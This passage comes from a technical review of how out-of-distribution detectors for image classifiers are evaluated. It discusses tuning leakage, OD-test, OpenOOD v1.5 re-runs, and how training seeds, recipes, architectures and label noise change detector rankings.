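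| Detector | How it uses OOD images | Tested on the same OOD dataset | Tested on a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN-0 on features | To choose a checkpoint | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| OpenGAN-0 on pixels | To choose a checkpoint | 99.9 | 94.4 |
| Binary classifier on features | For training | 99.1 | 89.3 |
| Binary classifier on pixels | For training | 99.9 | 51.2 |

The version of OpenGAN-0 that works on features loses only 1.7 points when the OOD dataset changes, but the tests may be too easy. The CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST images had to be enlarged to match TinyImageNet, which probably makes them blurrier than the ID images. A detector could use that blur to identify them, whichever dataset was used to select its checkpoint. The version that works on pixels is less reliable. Its AUROC on MNIST is 99.3% when the checkpoint is selected using SVHN images and 55.0% when it is selected using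 CIFAR-10 images.

Kong and Ramanan also tested OpenGAN-0 on individual pixels of street scenes, using different photographs for selection and testing. It scored 70.9% there, below MSP's 72.1%.

Unstable training may explain much of the OpenOOD result. Over three runs, OpenGAN's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 15.5 points, compared with 0.4 for MSP. A poor match between OpenGAN and OpenOOD's networks, or a problem in the re-run, could also have contributed. The 97.3% didn't carry over to another setting, but nobody has measured how much of it came from selecting on the test images.

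### Training on the same kind of outliers

Some methods use OOD images for training as well as for choosing settings. The best known is Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier on ID images and a large set of OOD images so that it learns to be less confident about the OOD images.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test measures a detector's ability to recognize unfamiliar images only if the test images are unfamiliar to it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier trains on apples as examples of OOD images, and the test set also contains apples. The network can then learn to reject apples just as it learns to recognize trucks, which is ordinary supervised classification with one more class.

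Zhang and colleagues found this fault in the first version of OpenOOD, where some classes in the OOD training data also appeared in the OOD test data. For version 1.5, they built a new OOD training set for CIFAR. They started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that aren't in TinyImageNet and used the WordNet hierarchy to remove 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, which left 597 that don't overlap with the test classes. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. They didn't test methods that train on outliers on ImageNet-1K, partly because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test data.

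Outlier Exposure still does well on the corrected benchmark, but its advantage over MSP depends on the test data:

| ID dataset | MSP, near-OOD | Outlier Exposure, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | Outlier Exposure, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

On all three ID datasets, the gain is larger for near-OOD data than for far-OOD data, and on ImageNet-200 the far-OOD score gets worse. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger near-OOD gain to the training outliers' resemblance to TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The outliers and TinyImageNet share no classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs.

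Outlier Exposure's higher near-OOD average on CIFAR-100 could come entirely from TinyImageNet, whose images are like the training outliers. MSP scores 78.47% on CIFAR-10 and 82.07% on TinyImageNet, while Outlier Exposure averages 88.30% over the two. If Outlier Exposure detected TinyImageNet perfectly, it would beat MSP there by almost 18 points but score only 76.60% on CIFAR-10, which is below MSP's score.

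OOD training data doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Zhang and colleagues trained three other methods on the same outliers, and their near-OOD scores on CIFAR-100 were 77.07%, 78.02% and 80.95%. Only the last beat MSP, by 0.68 points.

The binary classifiers in Kong and Ramanan's results are an extreme case. They detect new images from an OOD dataset almost perfectly when trained on pixels to separate ID images from that dataset. They average 51.2% on other OOD datasets, so they have learned essentially nothing about OOD images in general.

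### Testing on a third dataset

The obvious remedy is to tune on one OOD dataset and test on another. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, turned this into a protocol called OD-test:

1. Train the detector's underlying model on an ID dataset.
2. Choose one OOD dataset, and use it with held-out ID images to fit the detector's settings, including its threshold.
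3. Test the result on new ID images and a third dataset, which the detector has never encountered.
4. Repeat for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

They compared this with the usual two-dataset test, using nine image sources that included handwritten digits, 96 by 96 pixel photographs and random noise. They ran each detector through 46 two-dataset tests and 308 three-dataset tests. Every test weighted ID and OOD images equally, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

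A binary classifier trained on ID and OOD images was nearly perfect when the evaluation used two datasets, but its average accuracy was 68% when a third was added. The detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the OOD data generally lost the most accuracy. A two-dataset comparison can therefore rank the wrong detector first as well as inflate all the scores.

ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold, did best on the larger and more varied images. This supports Liang and colleagues' claim that ODIN doesn't depend much on its tuning data. But its average accuracy on those images was below 80%, far from the near-perfect AUROCs in many of the original paper's tests.

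These accuracies aren't directly comparable with AUROCs, because they also depend on the threshold. A detector could rank a third dataset's images well and still have low accuracy because its threshold was chosen to suit the second dataset. Some of the 308 combinations are also unrealistic, since few people would use handwritten digits to tune a detector for photographs. Averaging over every combination avoids favouring any one choice, but it doesn't show how accurate a detector would be if a careful user tuned it on data that resemble the expected inputs.

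*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) applies a similar rule to MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis and its own method. It assumes that one OOD dataset is available for choosing hyperparameters, and averages the results over all the other OOD datasets and over five trained networks.

### New classes from an old source

OpenOOD v1.5 uses a fixed validation set for each benchmark, which takes much less compute than cycling through every combination. For CIFAR, the set has 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes, and for ImageNet, it has 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. None of the validation classes appears in the test data. Zhang and colleagues use these images, together with held-out in-distribution images, to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints.

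But the rest of TinyImageNet is a near-OOD test set for CIFAR, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. Separate classes keep a detector from learning the test objects, but it can still adapt to how a source selects, frames or resizes its photographs, and detectors do react to such differences. Any advantage is limited because the shared source supplies only one of six test sets for CIFAR and one of five for ImageNet.

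A result from February 2026 helps to test this remedy. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* shows that changing the tuning dataset can change the ranking of detectors, and proposes a method that uses only the classifier's own training data. The method creates artificial OOD data by hiding some of the classes:

1. Choose $M$ classes at random and train a copy of the network without them. The hidden classes are now OOD for that copy.
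2. Repeat this with other random choices to get $N$ copies, and draw $S$ tuning sets of ID and hidden-class images for each.
3. Search for the detector settings $\phi$ that work best on average over all the copies and tuning sets.
4. Do the same for several values of $M$, and keep the value that scores best on newly drawn tuning sets.
5. Apply the chosen settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

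The quantity that step 3 optimizes is

$$Q_M(\phi) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,\,j} q\big(\phi, f_i, A_{ij}, B_{ij}\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th copy of the network, $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the ID and hidden-class images in its $j$-th tuning set, and $q$ is the detector's performance on them, in this case its AUROC. Averaging over many copies makes the result less dependent on which classes happened to be hidden.

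Hiding different numbers of classes in step 4 creates tasks of different difficulty, so the value of $M$ with the best score may just be the one that produced the easiest task. The choice often makes little difference in practice, but for ASH on ImageNet-200, the procedure chose the value with the lowest test AUROC of the four it tried (88.39%, against 89.26% for the best). That poor choice is a good sign that nobody chose $M$ on the test data.

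The paper compares the method with two ways of making artificial OOD data that need less computation: generating images of random noise, and making small adversarial changes to ID images, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The comparison covers five detectors and 27 combinations of network and OOD dataset. The table counts the combinations in which hidden classes gave the best AUROC. Its last column shows the average change in AUROC, over the near- and far-OOD results for four ID datasets, when hidden classes replace OpenOOD's validation images.

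| Detector | Settings to tune | Wins for hidden classes, out of 27 | Change from OpenOOD's tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 13 | −0.1 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | +0.2 |
| KNN | 1 | 15 | −0.3 |
| VRA | 3 | 17 | −1.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 22 | −1.3 |

The detectors VRA and PLF, which reshape a network's features more flexibly than ReAct does, clearly benefit more from hiding classes than from noise or adversarial changes. For detectors with one setting, the choice of method matters less, and some wins are tiny, such as KNN's six on CIFAR-10, which are all by less than 0.1 points. According to the paper's text, PLF has wins on all five OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, but the results table shows wins on three.

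The last column fits Shafaei and colleagues' finding about flexible detectors. Detectors with one setting do about as well without real OOD images, while those with three or seven lose more than a point on average. The paper describes the method as having no "appreciable performance loss", but this understates the loss for PLF, whose near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 falls from 89.74% to 86.75%, moving it from second to fourth among the five detectors. Even when a comparison gives every detector the same OOD validation images, it favours those that can make the most of the images.

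The ImageNet results also bear on the shared-source problem. OpenOOD's ImageNet validation images come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test source. When hidden classes from the ID dataset replace these images for tuning, all five detectors do worse on far-OOD data for both ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, by 0.25 to 3.37 points, while eight of the ten near-OOD results improve. Tuning on OpenImage-O could help a detector with that source's style. Another possible explanation is that far-OOD images of any style prepare a detector better for far-OOD tests than hidden classes do, since hidden classes are closer to near-OOD data. Separate results for OpenImage-O and the other two far-OOD sets would help distinguish these explanations.

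The CIFAR results don't clearly support an effect of style. The validation images come from a near-OOD source, but only six of the ten near-OOD results get worse without them.

Hiding classes also takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 experiments needed 50 extra networks, and the CIFAR-100 experiments needed 80. This is manageable for small classifiers but, according to the paper, could take too much computation for large language models.

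### When a user has real examples

Tuning on realistic OOD images is sometimes legitimate. A company that already runs a classifier may have a record of the odd inputs it has received, and it should use them.

Cityscapes labels the pixels of street photographs with 19 classes. The photographs also show things outside those classes, such as strollers and wheelchairs, and most researchers ignore those pixels. Kong and Ramanan used them as real OOD examples. On 500 separate photographs, MSP had an AUROC of 72.1%. A binary classifier trained on the network's features, with the ignored pixels as OOD examples, reached 86.1%, and the full version of OpenGAN reached 88.5%. Fifty photographs with such pixels were enough for the classifier to beat the methods that didn't train on OOD examples.

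Here the tuning and test data come from the same source because a user's past and future inputs would too, so testing on a completely different OOD dataset would be less realistic for that user. The comparison is fair if the test images are new and every competing method can use the same examples. Sharing a source doesn't justify ODIN's separate settings for each test set, because a user has to choose one setting before knowing what the next input will be.

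The user's examples may also leave out important kinds of outlier. Shafaei and colleagues advise collecting as wide a variety of outliers as possible and choosing a method that is unlikely to overfit to them. For example, in Kong and Ramanan's cross-dataset tests, the binary classifier that works on features had an AUROC of 99.9% when they trained it with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and tested it on more of them, but 69.9% when they tested it on street scenes.

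## How the trained network changes the ranking

A post-hoc detector's score depends on how the underlying network was trained as well as on the detector's formula. Training involves many choices that papers rarely discuss, such as when to stop and which random seed to use (the number that determines the network's starting weights and other random choices). The same detectors can rank differently on two networks that classify equally well.

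### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a deep ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. They did the same with a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, on CIFAR-100. They ran seven detectors on every network. MSP, maximum logit and energy use the class outputs, while KNN, Mahalanobis and two versions of LOF use the features. LOF (local outlier factor) checks whether an input has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. One version uses straight-line distance and the other uses the angle between feature vectors.

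These are the ResNet results, with means and standard deviations over the ten networks. The places are each detector's best and worst ranks out of seven.

| Detector | AUROC, SVHN as OOD | Places | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as OOD | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 1–3 | 85.9 ± 0.4 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 1–5 | 87.7 ± 0.4 | 2 |
| Energy | 84.3 ± 1.5 | 2–6 | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 1 |
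| LOF, distance | 83.0 ± 7.0 | 1–4 | 60.2 ± 3.8 | 4–6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 ± 6.3 | 4–7 | 63.9 ± 6.8 | 4–6 |
| KNN | 76.8 ± 14.9 | 1–7 | 64.3 ± 7.7 | 4–7 |
| LOF, angle | 70.8 ± 6.3 | 6–7 | 57.8 ± 3.4 | 4–7 |

The networks' classification accuracy hardly changed across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, but KNN's AUROC on SVHN differed by 50.0 points between the best network and the worst. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, KNN scored at most 50% on the worst network, which is no better than guessing. KNN ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the seed.

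Szyc and colleagues compare this spread with the margins by which detectors usually win. In eight comparisons from the first version of OpenOOD, the winner led the runner-up by 0.1 to 2.5 points. KNN's standard deviation of 14.9 points is about six times the largest of these margins. According to Zhang and colleagues, that version used only one training run, so readers couldn't tell how much the results would have changed with another seed.

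The comparison is a little unfair to small margins, though. Detectors tested on the same network share its quirks, so what matters is how much the lead of detector $A$ over detector $B$ varies:

$$\mathrm{SD}(A-B) = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are their standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, energy's mean is only 0.03 points above maximum logit's, and each has a standard deviation of 0.42. Energy still won on all ten networks, because the two scores rise and fall together. A tiny lead can therefore be repeatable. This doesn't rescue KNN on SVHN, where its lead over MSP must have a standard deviation of at least 14.89 − 1.09 = 13.8 points, however closely the two are correlated.

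Szyc and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that a detector's rank "could be selected in almost any order" by looking at the seed. Choosing a lucky seed could change the winner on SVHN, but Mahalanobis never finished above fourth there. On the harder pairs of similar datasets, the seed couldn't change the winner. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the top three were the same on all ten networks, and the top three were also fixed for MobileNet with CIFAR-10 as OOD.

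### Architecture details, stopping, splits and augmentation

Networks with the same architecture name can differ. ResNets were designed for large photographs, and programmers adapt them to CIFAR's tiny images in different ways. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions of a roughly 100-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 92.9% to 94.5%, but the maximum logit method's AUROC with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data was 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1%. KNN ranked first on two versions and angle-based LOF on the third.

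The paper reports one result for each version, so some of these differences could come from the random seed. Maximum logit's 19-point drop is probably too large to be a seed effect, since the method varied by less than five points in the ten-seed experiment. KNN's 4.7-point difference between versions could easily be one.

To study the effect of when training stops, Szyc and colleagues saved the network after every epoch and tested the detectors on each saved version. Late in training, accuracy barely changed, but AUROC with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data still fluctuated enough to change the detectors' ranking. With the other CIFAR dataset instead, AUROC fluctuated less and the ranking stayed the same.

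They also pooled the ID training and test images and split them again in ten ways. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, four detectors each came first at least once. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, energy, maximum logit and MSP ranked first, second and third in every split. Standard benchmarks fix the split, so this variation rarely affects published comparisons, but it can affect people who have to split their own dataset.

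The choice of test images mattered much less than the choice of trained network. Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 OOD images at random 100 times, and a detector's AUROC typically differed by about one point between its highest and lowest draws. Testing on more images of house numbers wouldn't settle which detector is best if the answer depends on the network.

Data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, has a larger effect on the ranking, but it also changes accuracy. Across six augmentation strategies, the CIFAR-10 ResNet's accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 94.8%. With SVHN as the OOD data, four different detectors ranked first under at least one strategy. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, energy ranked first under five strategies and MSP under the sixth.

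That sixth strategy was MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the MixUp network gave MSP an AUROC of 88.6%, maximum logit 51.3% and energy 29.1%. Energy, unlike MSP, depends on the overall level of the logits, and on this network the SVHN images must usually have had higher energy scores than the CIFAR-10 images. Testing only on this network would give a misleading picture of energy and maximum logit.

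### Is KNN always this unstable?

Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability to the detectors' dependence on where the training images lie in feature space, which affects KNN, Mahalanobis and LOF. Retraining can rearrange these images without moving many across the boundaries between classes, and classification accuracy depends only on whether images fall on the correct side. Their ResNet has about 2,000 features and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is not much data for describing a class in so many dimensions. Mahalanobis, for example, requires estimating a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries.

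This explanation is reasonable for the ResNet results, but it doesn't fit all the results in the same paper. Szyc and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to sort news articles into three subjects, and used science and technology articles as OOD. MSP, which uses the class probabilities, was the least stable detector there. Over eight seeds, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, compared with 5.2 for KNN and 2.6 for Mahalanobis. On MobileNet with SVHN as OOD, both versions of LOF varied less than any of the three output-based scores.

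KNN's results varied much less in OpenOOD v1.5. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation of only 0.20 points for near-OOD data and 0.14 for far-OOD data. The table compares their set-up with two of Szyc and colleagues' experiments. Each pair of standard deviations lists SVHN and then CIFAR-100 in the first two columns, and far-OOD and then near-OOD data in the third.

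| | Szyc and colleagues, seeds | Szyc and colleagues, splits | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10 deep ResNets | 10 deep ResNets | 3 ResNet-18s |
| Mean accuracy | 92.7% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| Training ends | When the loss stops falling | When the loss stops falling | After 100 epochs |
| KNN, SD | 14.89 / 7.68 | 3.13 / 4.06 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| Mahalanobis, SD | 6.29 / 6.84 | 1.96 / 2.93 | 1.36 / 2.40 |
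| MSP, SD | 1.09 / 0.42 | 2.04 / 0.33 | 0.43 / 0.25 |

Averaging over datasets explains only a small part of why OpenOOD's standard deviations are so low. SVHN is one of four datasets in the far group. If KNN's score had a standard deviation of 14.89 points on SVHN and did not vary on the other three, the group average would have a standard deviation of 14.89/4 = 3.7 points. The same calculation for CIFAR-100, one of two datasets in the near group, gives 3.8. Variation on the other datasets would have to cancel almost all of this to produce OpenOOD's standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.20.

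Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, OpenOOD's measured value of 0.20 is compatible with a true value of up to about 1.3, which is still far below 7.7.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the networks or from how the researchers ran KNN. The training schedules may explain some of it. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly over a fixed 100 epochs, so the weights should have changed little near the end. Szyc and colleagues stopped when the training loss had not fallen for ten epochs, so a different seed could also change the stopping epoch, which they had found matters on SVHN. The number of features may also contribute, since a ResNet-18 has only 512.

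Szyc and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the seed figure is unusually large. When they changed the data split, KNN's standard deviation on SVHN was 3.1 points instead of 14.9, even though the networks also had different training images. Those networks were more accurate, so something other than the split had changed between the two experiments. Szyc and colleagues give many settings only in their published code, so a reader can't tell from the paper what else changed, or whether KNN used feature vectors scaled to length 1, as its inventors recommend.

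OpenOOD's small spread is compatible with the larger one. OpenOOD shows that KNN can be very stable under one training recipe, and Szyc and colleagues show that it can be useless under another that produces a respectable classifier. KNN's near-OOD score on OpenOOD is 0.84 points above that of the next-best post-hoc detector, relative Mahalanobis. That lead is several times either detector's standard deviation, so KNN would probably still lead after retraining with the same recipe, but it may not with a different one. KNN beats energy by 3.1 points on OpenOOD's near group, but in Szyc and colleagues' seed experiment energy beats KNN by 23.5 points on CIFAR-100, one of the two datasets in that group.

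On OpenOOD, some detectors vary more than KNN across the same three networks. The near-OOD standard deviation is 2.40 points for Mahalanobis and 4.83 for GRAM, which compares correlations between features with the range found in each ID class.

### 56 training recipes for one architecture

*One Model, Many Behaviors* tests the effect of training recipes on a larger scale. It runs 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, retuning the detectors for each network. The recipes include the original one, many kinds of augmentation, adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network), self-supervised learning and several newer recipes designed for high accuracy. The eight OOD sets range from NINCO to handwritten digits and simple synthetic images.

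Averaged over all the detectors, a more accurate classifier tends to be better at detecting OOD inputs only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level the original recipe reaches. Researchers often assume that the relationship holds in general. Below that level, where most of the networks are adversarially trained, accuracy and AUROC have a rank correlation of 0.38. Above it the correlation is −0.08, and over all 56 networks it is 0.04. The average decline in AUROC at high accuracy is slight, but it is sharp for some detectors, including ReAct and SCALE.

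The paper examines four of the networks in an analysis that uses iNaturalist as the OOD dataset. CutMix replaces a patch of one training image with a patch of another and mixes their labels. TorchVision 2 is a newer recipe that combines MixUp, CutMix and other techniques. These are the FPR@95 figures:

| Recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct | ReAct's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62 | 16.75 | 13.87 |
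| MixUp | 57.70 | 40.46 | 17.24 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 | 12.42 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 | −11.03 |

All three newer recipes produce more accurate classifiers than the original, but both detectors perform worse with each of them. ReAct still clearly beats maximum logit on the first three networks but does worse than it on the fourth. The newer recipes change the pattern of activations that ReAct relies on. ReAct caps high activations, and TorchVision 2 leaves much less for it to cap because the features are much smaller and the share of activations near zero is more than a hundred times higher.

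Similar techniques can also improve one detector while making another worse. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results for ImageNet-200, a variant of MixUp called RegMixup raises MSP's AUROC from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowers ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%. MSP's lead over ASH grows from about one percentage point to almost five.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the interaction between detector and network accounts for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the detector (7%) or the network (10%) alone. Only the type of OOD data accounts for more (34%). Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rises to about a third. Testing every detector on one network therefore can't distinguish a good detector from one that happens to suit that network.

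The study uses only one network per recipe, so the 21% includes some variation between seeds. This variation is probably small. Across Zhang and colleagues' three training runs on ImageNet-200, most post-hoc detectors have standard deviations below one point, far less than the changes in the table above.

SCALE has the best average rank over the 56 networks, but that rank is only 5.15 out of 21, so it is well below first place on many of them. Its performance also varies a lot between training recipes. GRAM has a slightly worse average rank, 6.54, but is more consistent. Its AUROC is on average only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original one. The average drop is 2.2 points for fDBD, which uses the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes. The paper recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative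 Mahalanobis, for networks trained with heavy augmentation or regularization. It describes the usual benchmark leaders as reliable for networks trained in the original way.

This advice depends partly on which networks the study included. Its 56 recipes are not a random sample of those in use. Adversarially trained networks, for example, are much less common in practice than in the study. With a different set of networks, a different method could rank first on average.

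GRAM's high rank is also surprising because it does badly in OpenOOD v1.5. On the original ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7% for GRAM and 76.0% for MSP. *One Model, Many Behaviors* uses a different version of the code, which follows the official GRAM implementation and reads features from several layers. The paper also tests on digits and synthetic images, where early layers are especially useful. Without results for both versions on the same images, we can't tell how much of GRAM's improvement comes from each change.

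### From ResNets to transformers

The ranking also changes with the architecture. Zhang and colleagues ran several strong post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 and on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH and ReAct are the top two on the ResNet but do much worse on both transformers. Relative Mahalanobis does much better on the transformers than on the ResNet. The transformers are about five percentage points more accurate at classification (81.1% and 81.6%, against 76.2%), but have no clear overall advantage at OOD detection.

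ReAct's decline on the transformers could be due to their architecture, their training recipes or both. The recipes differed from the ResNet's, and the TorchVision 2 results show that a recipe alone can ruin ReAct's performance on a ResNet. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports a small check with four ViT-B/16 networks, which four research groups had trained in different ways on ImageNet-1K alone. KNN, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM hold up fairly well on these networks, while the detectors that reshape activations get much worse. Four networks are too few to separate the effects of architecture and recipe. Still, both comparisons suggest that a high rank on the original ResNet-50 is weak evidence that a detector will do well on a transformer.

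### Wrong labels in the training data

The networks above learned from carefully checked labels, which many organisations don't have. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels. It used 22 sets of labels, some with real mistakes by human annotators and others with the same number of artificial mistakes. It also used three small architectures: a ResNet-18, a compact transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. With three seeds and two checkpoints for each combination of architecture and label set, there were 396 classifiers.

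The median AUROC over all detectors and networks fell by more than five points when only 9% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong. The ranking changed too. The table gives six detectors' best AUROCs on CIFAR-100 with correct labels and with about 40% of the labels wrong. Each figure is a median over seven OOD datasets.

| Detector | Correct labels | Human mistakes | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 84.85 | 77.47 | 79.85 |
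| ReAct | 83.76 | 73.57 | 67.55 |
| KNN | 83.29 | 75.67 | 71.35 |
| GRAM | 82.93 | 76.31 | 82.64 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.10 | 74.96 | 73.49 |
| MSP | 79.85 | 70.92 | 66.92 |

When the network is trained on correct labels, ReAct is slightly ahead of GRAM. It falls 2.7 points behind when the labels contain human mistakes and 15.1 points behind when the mistakes are random. Random mistakes were the hardest kind for most detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that a network can learn which classes people tend to confuse and be less confident about those, whereas random mistakes make it less confident about everything.

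Part of the explanation is that wrong labels make the classifier less accurate, and some detectors confuse its mistakes with OOD images. If a classifier's accuracy is $a$, a detector's AUROC is exactly

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}},$$

where the two terms compare OOD images with the ID images that the classifier gets right and wrong. On the ResNet-50s in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, MSP averages 90.7% on the first comparison and 67.7% on the second. KNN averages 89.1% and 84.0%, and GRAM 89.7% on both. If these figures stayed fixed, MSP would beat KNN on a classifier with an accuracy above about 91% and lose to it on any less accurate one. The order of the two detectors would then depend on how hard the classification task was.

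In the label-noise study, MSP's median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was only about 50%. Only GRAM, ViM and both forms of Mahalanobis had a median of at least 60%. The standard AUROC is higher for a detector that accepts ID images the classifier gets wrong, whether or not a user would want them accepted.

The figures in the table favour detectors whose performance varies a lot, because each figure comes from the best of 18 networks, chosen by test score. This matters most for GRAM and the multi-layer form of Mahalanobis. Both did best on the ResNet-18 and were often worse than guessing on the other two architectures, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues don't know why.

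Almost all the detectors also detected OOD inputs better with the checkpoint that had the highest validation accuracy than with the last one. The last checkpoint came after 100 epochs for the ResNet-18, 300 for the transformer and 500 for the MLP-Mixer, according to the supplement to *A noisy elephant in the room*. Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy required correctly labelled validation images, which a team with unreliable labels may not have.

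## Published claims against the OpenOOD re-runs

The test images, the tuning and the trained network can each determine which detector wins, so the best check on a published claim is to run many detectors on the same networks and data. OpenOOD does this for image classifiers. Its results support some published gains, especially on far-OOD images with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. But only one of 19 post-hoc detectors, a minor variant of MSP, beats MSP on every benchmark.

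### Two versions of the benchmark

In *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang, Wang and colleagues brought 35 methods into one code base, 22 from OOD detection and the rest from related fields such as anomaly detection. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, and ran each method once. If a method had settings to tune, they tried the five most common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation images.

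Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD version 1.5 in June 2023 and published a revised paper in October 2024. Version 1.5 covers about 40 methods and has four standard benchmarks, whose in-distribution (ID) datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. (ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computation.) Each benchmark has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group, so the main table has eight columns of AUROCs.

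For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and ran every post-hoc detector on the same three networks. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single published ResNet-50 with 76.18% accuracy, so those results don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

The benchmark has had no major update since version 1.5. Its leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has no news after June 2023. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's code page from June 2026, still lists that version as the latest release, although the code now supports more than 60 methods, including SCALE and AdaSCALE. Authors can ask to have their own methods added to the leaderboard, so an entry there isn't necessarily an independent re-run.

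*OpenOOD-VLM*, a separate code base for models that match images to text, is the closest thing to a successor. YBZh was still updating it in March 2026. Its main purpose is to release its developers' own methods, and it reproduces some others for reference, so it isn't a neutral comparison either.

### Seven detectors, as published and as re-run

For each of seven detectors, the table lists a prominent published claim and the AUROCs from OpenOOD version 1.5, written as near-OOD/far-OOD. The published figure for ASH comes from HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Imagenet 1K 12*, a list of results from papers. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether the two set-ups are similar enough to compare.

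| Detector | Published claim | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | (baseline) | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 | |
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 v. shrunken TinyImageNet: FPR@95 of 7.5%, against 40.8% for MSP | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 | No |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | CIFAR-10 v. SVHN: AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for MSP | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 | Partly |
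| Mahalanobis, several layers | CIFAR-10 v. SVHN: AUROC of 99.1%, against 96.7% for ODIN | 60.43 / 73.90 | 46.31 / 66.00 | 54.32 / 69.27 | 49.67 / 67.52 | No |
| Energy | CIFAR-10, six OOD datasets: beats MSP in 14 of 18 settings | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 | Partly |
| ReAct | ImageNet-1K v. iNaturalist: FPR@95 of 20.4%, against 55.7% without the cap | 87.11 / 90.42 | 80.77 / 80.39 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 | Partly |
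| KNN | CIFAR-10, five OOD datasets: FPR@95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 | Mostly |
| ViM | ImageNet-1K, four OOD datasets: AUROC of 90.9%, against 86.6% for the best baseline | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 | Partly |
| ASH | ImageNet-1K on a ResNet-50: AUROC of 95.1% | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 | Mostly |

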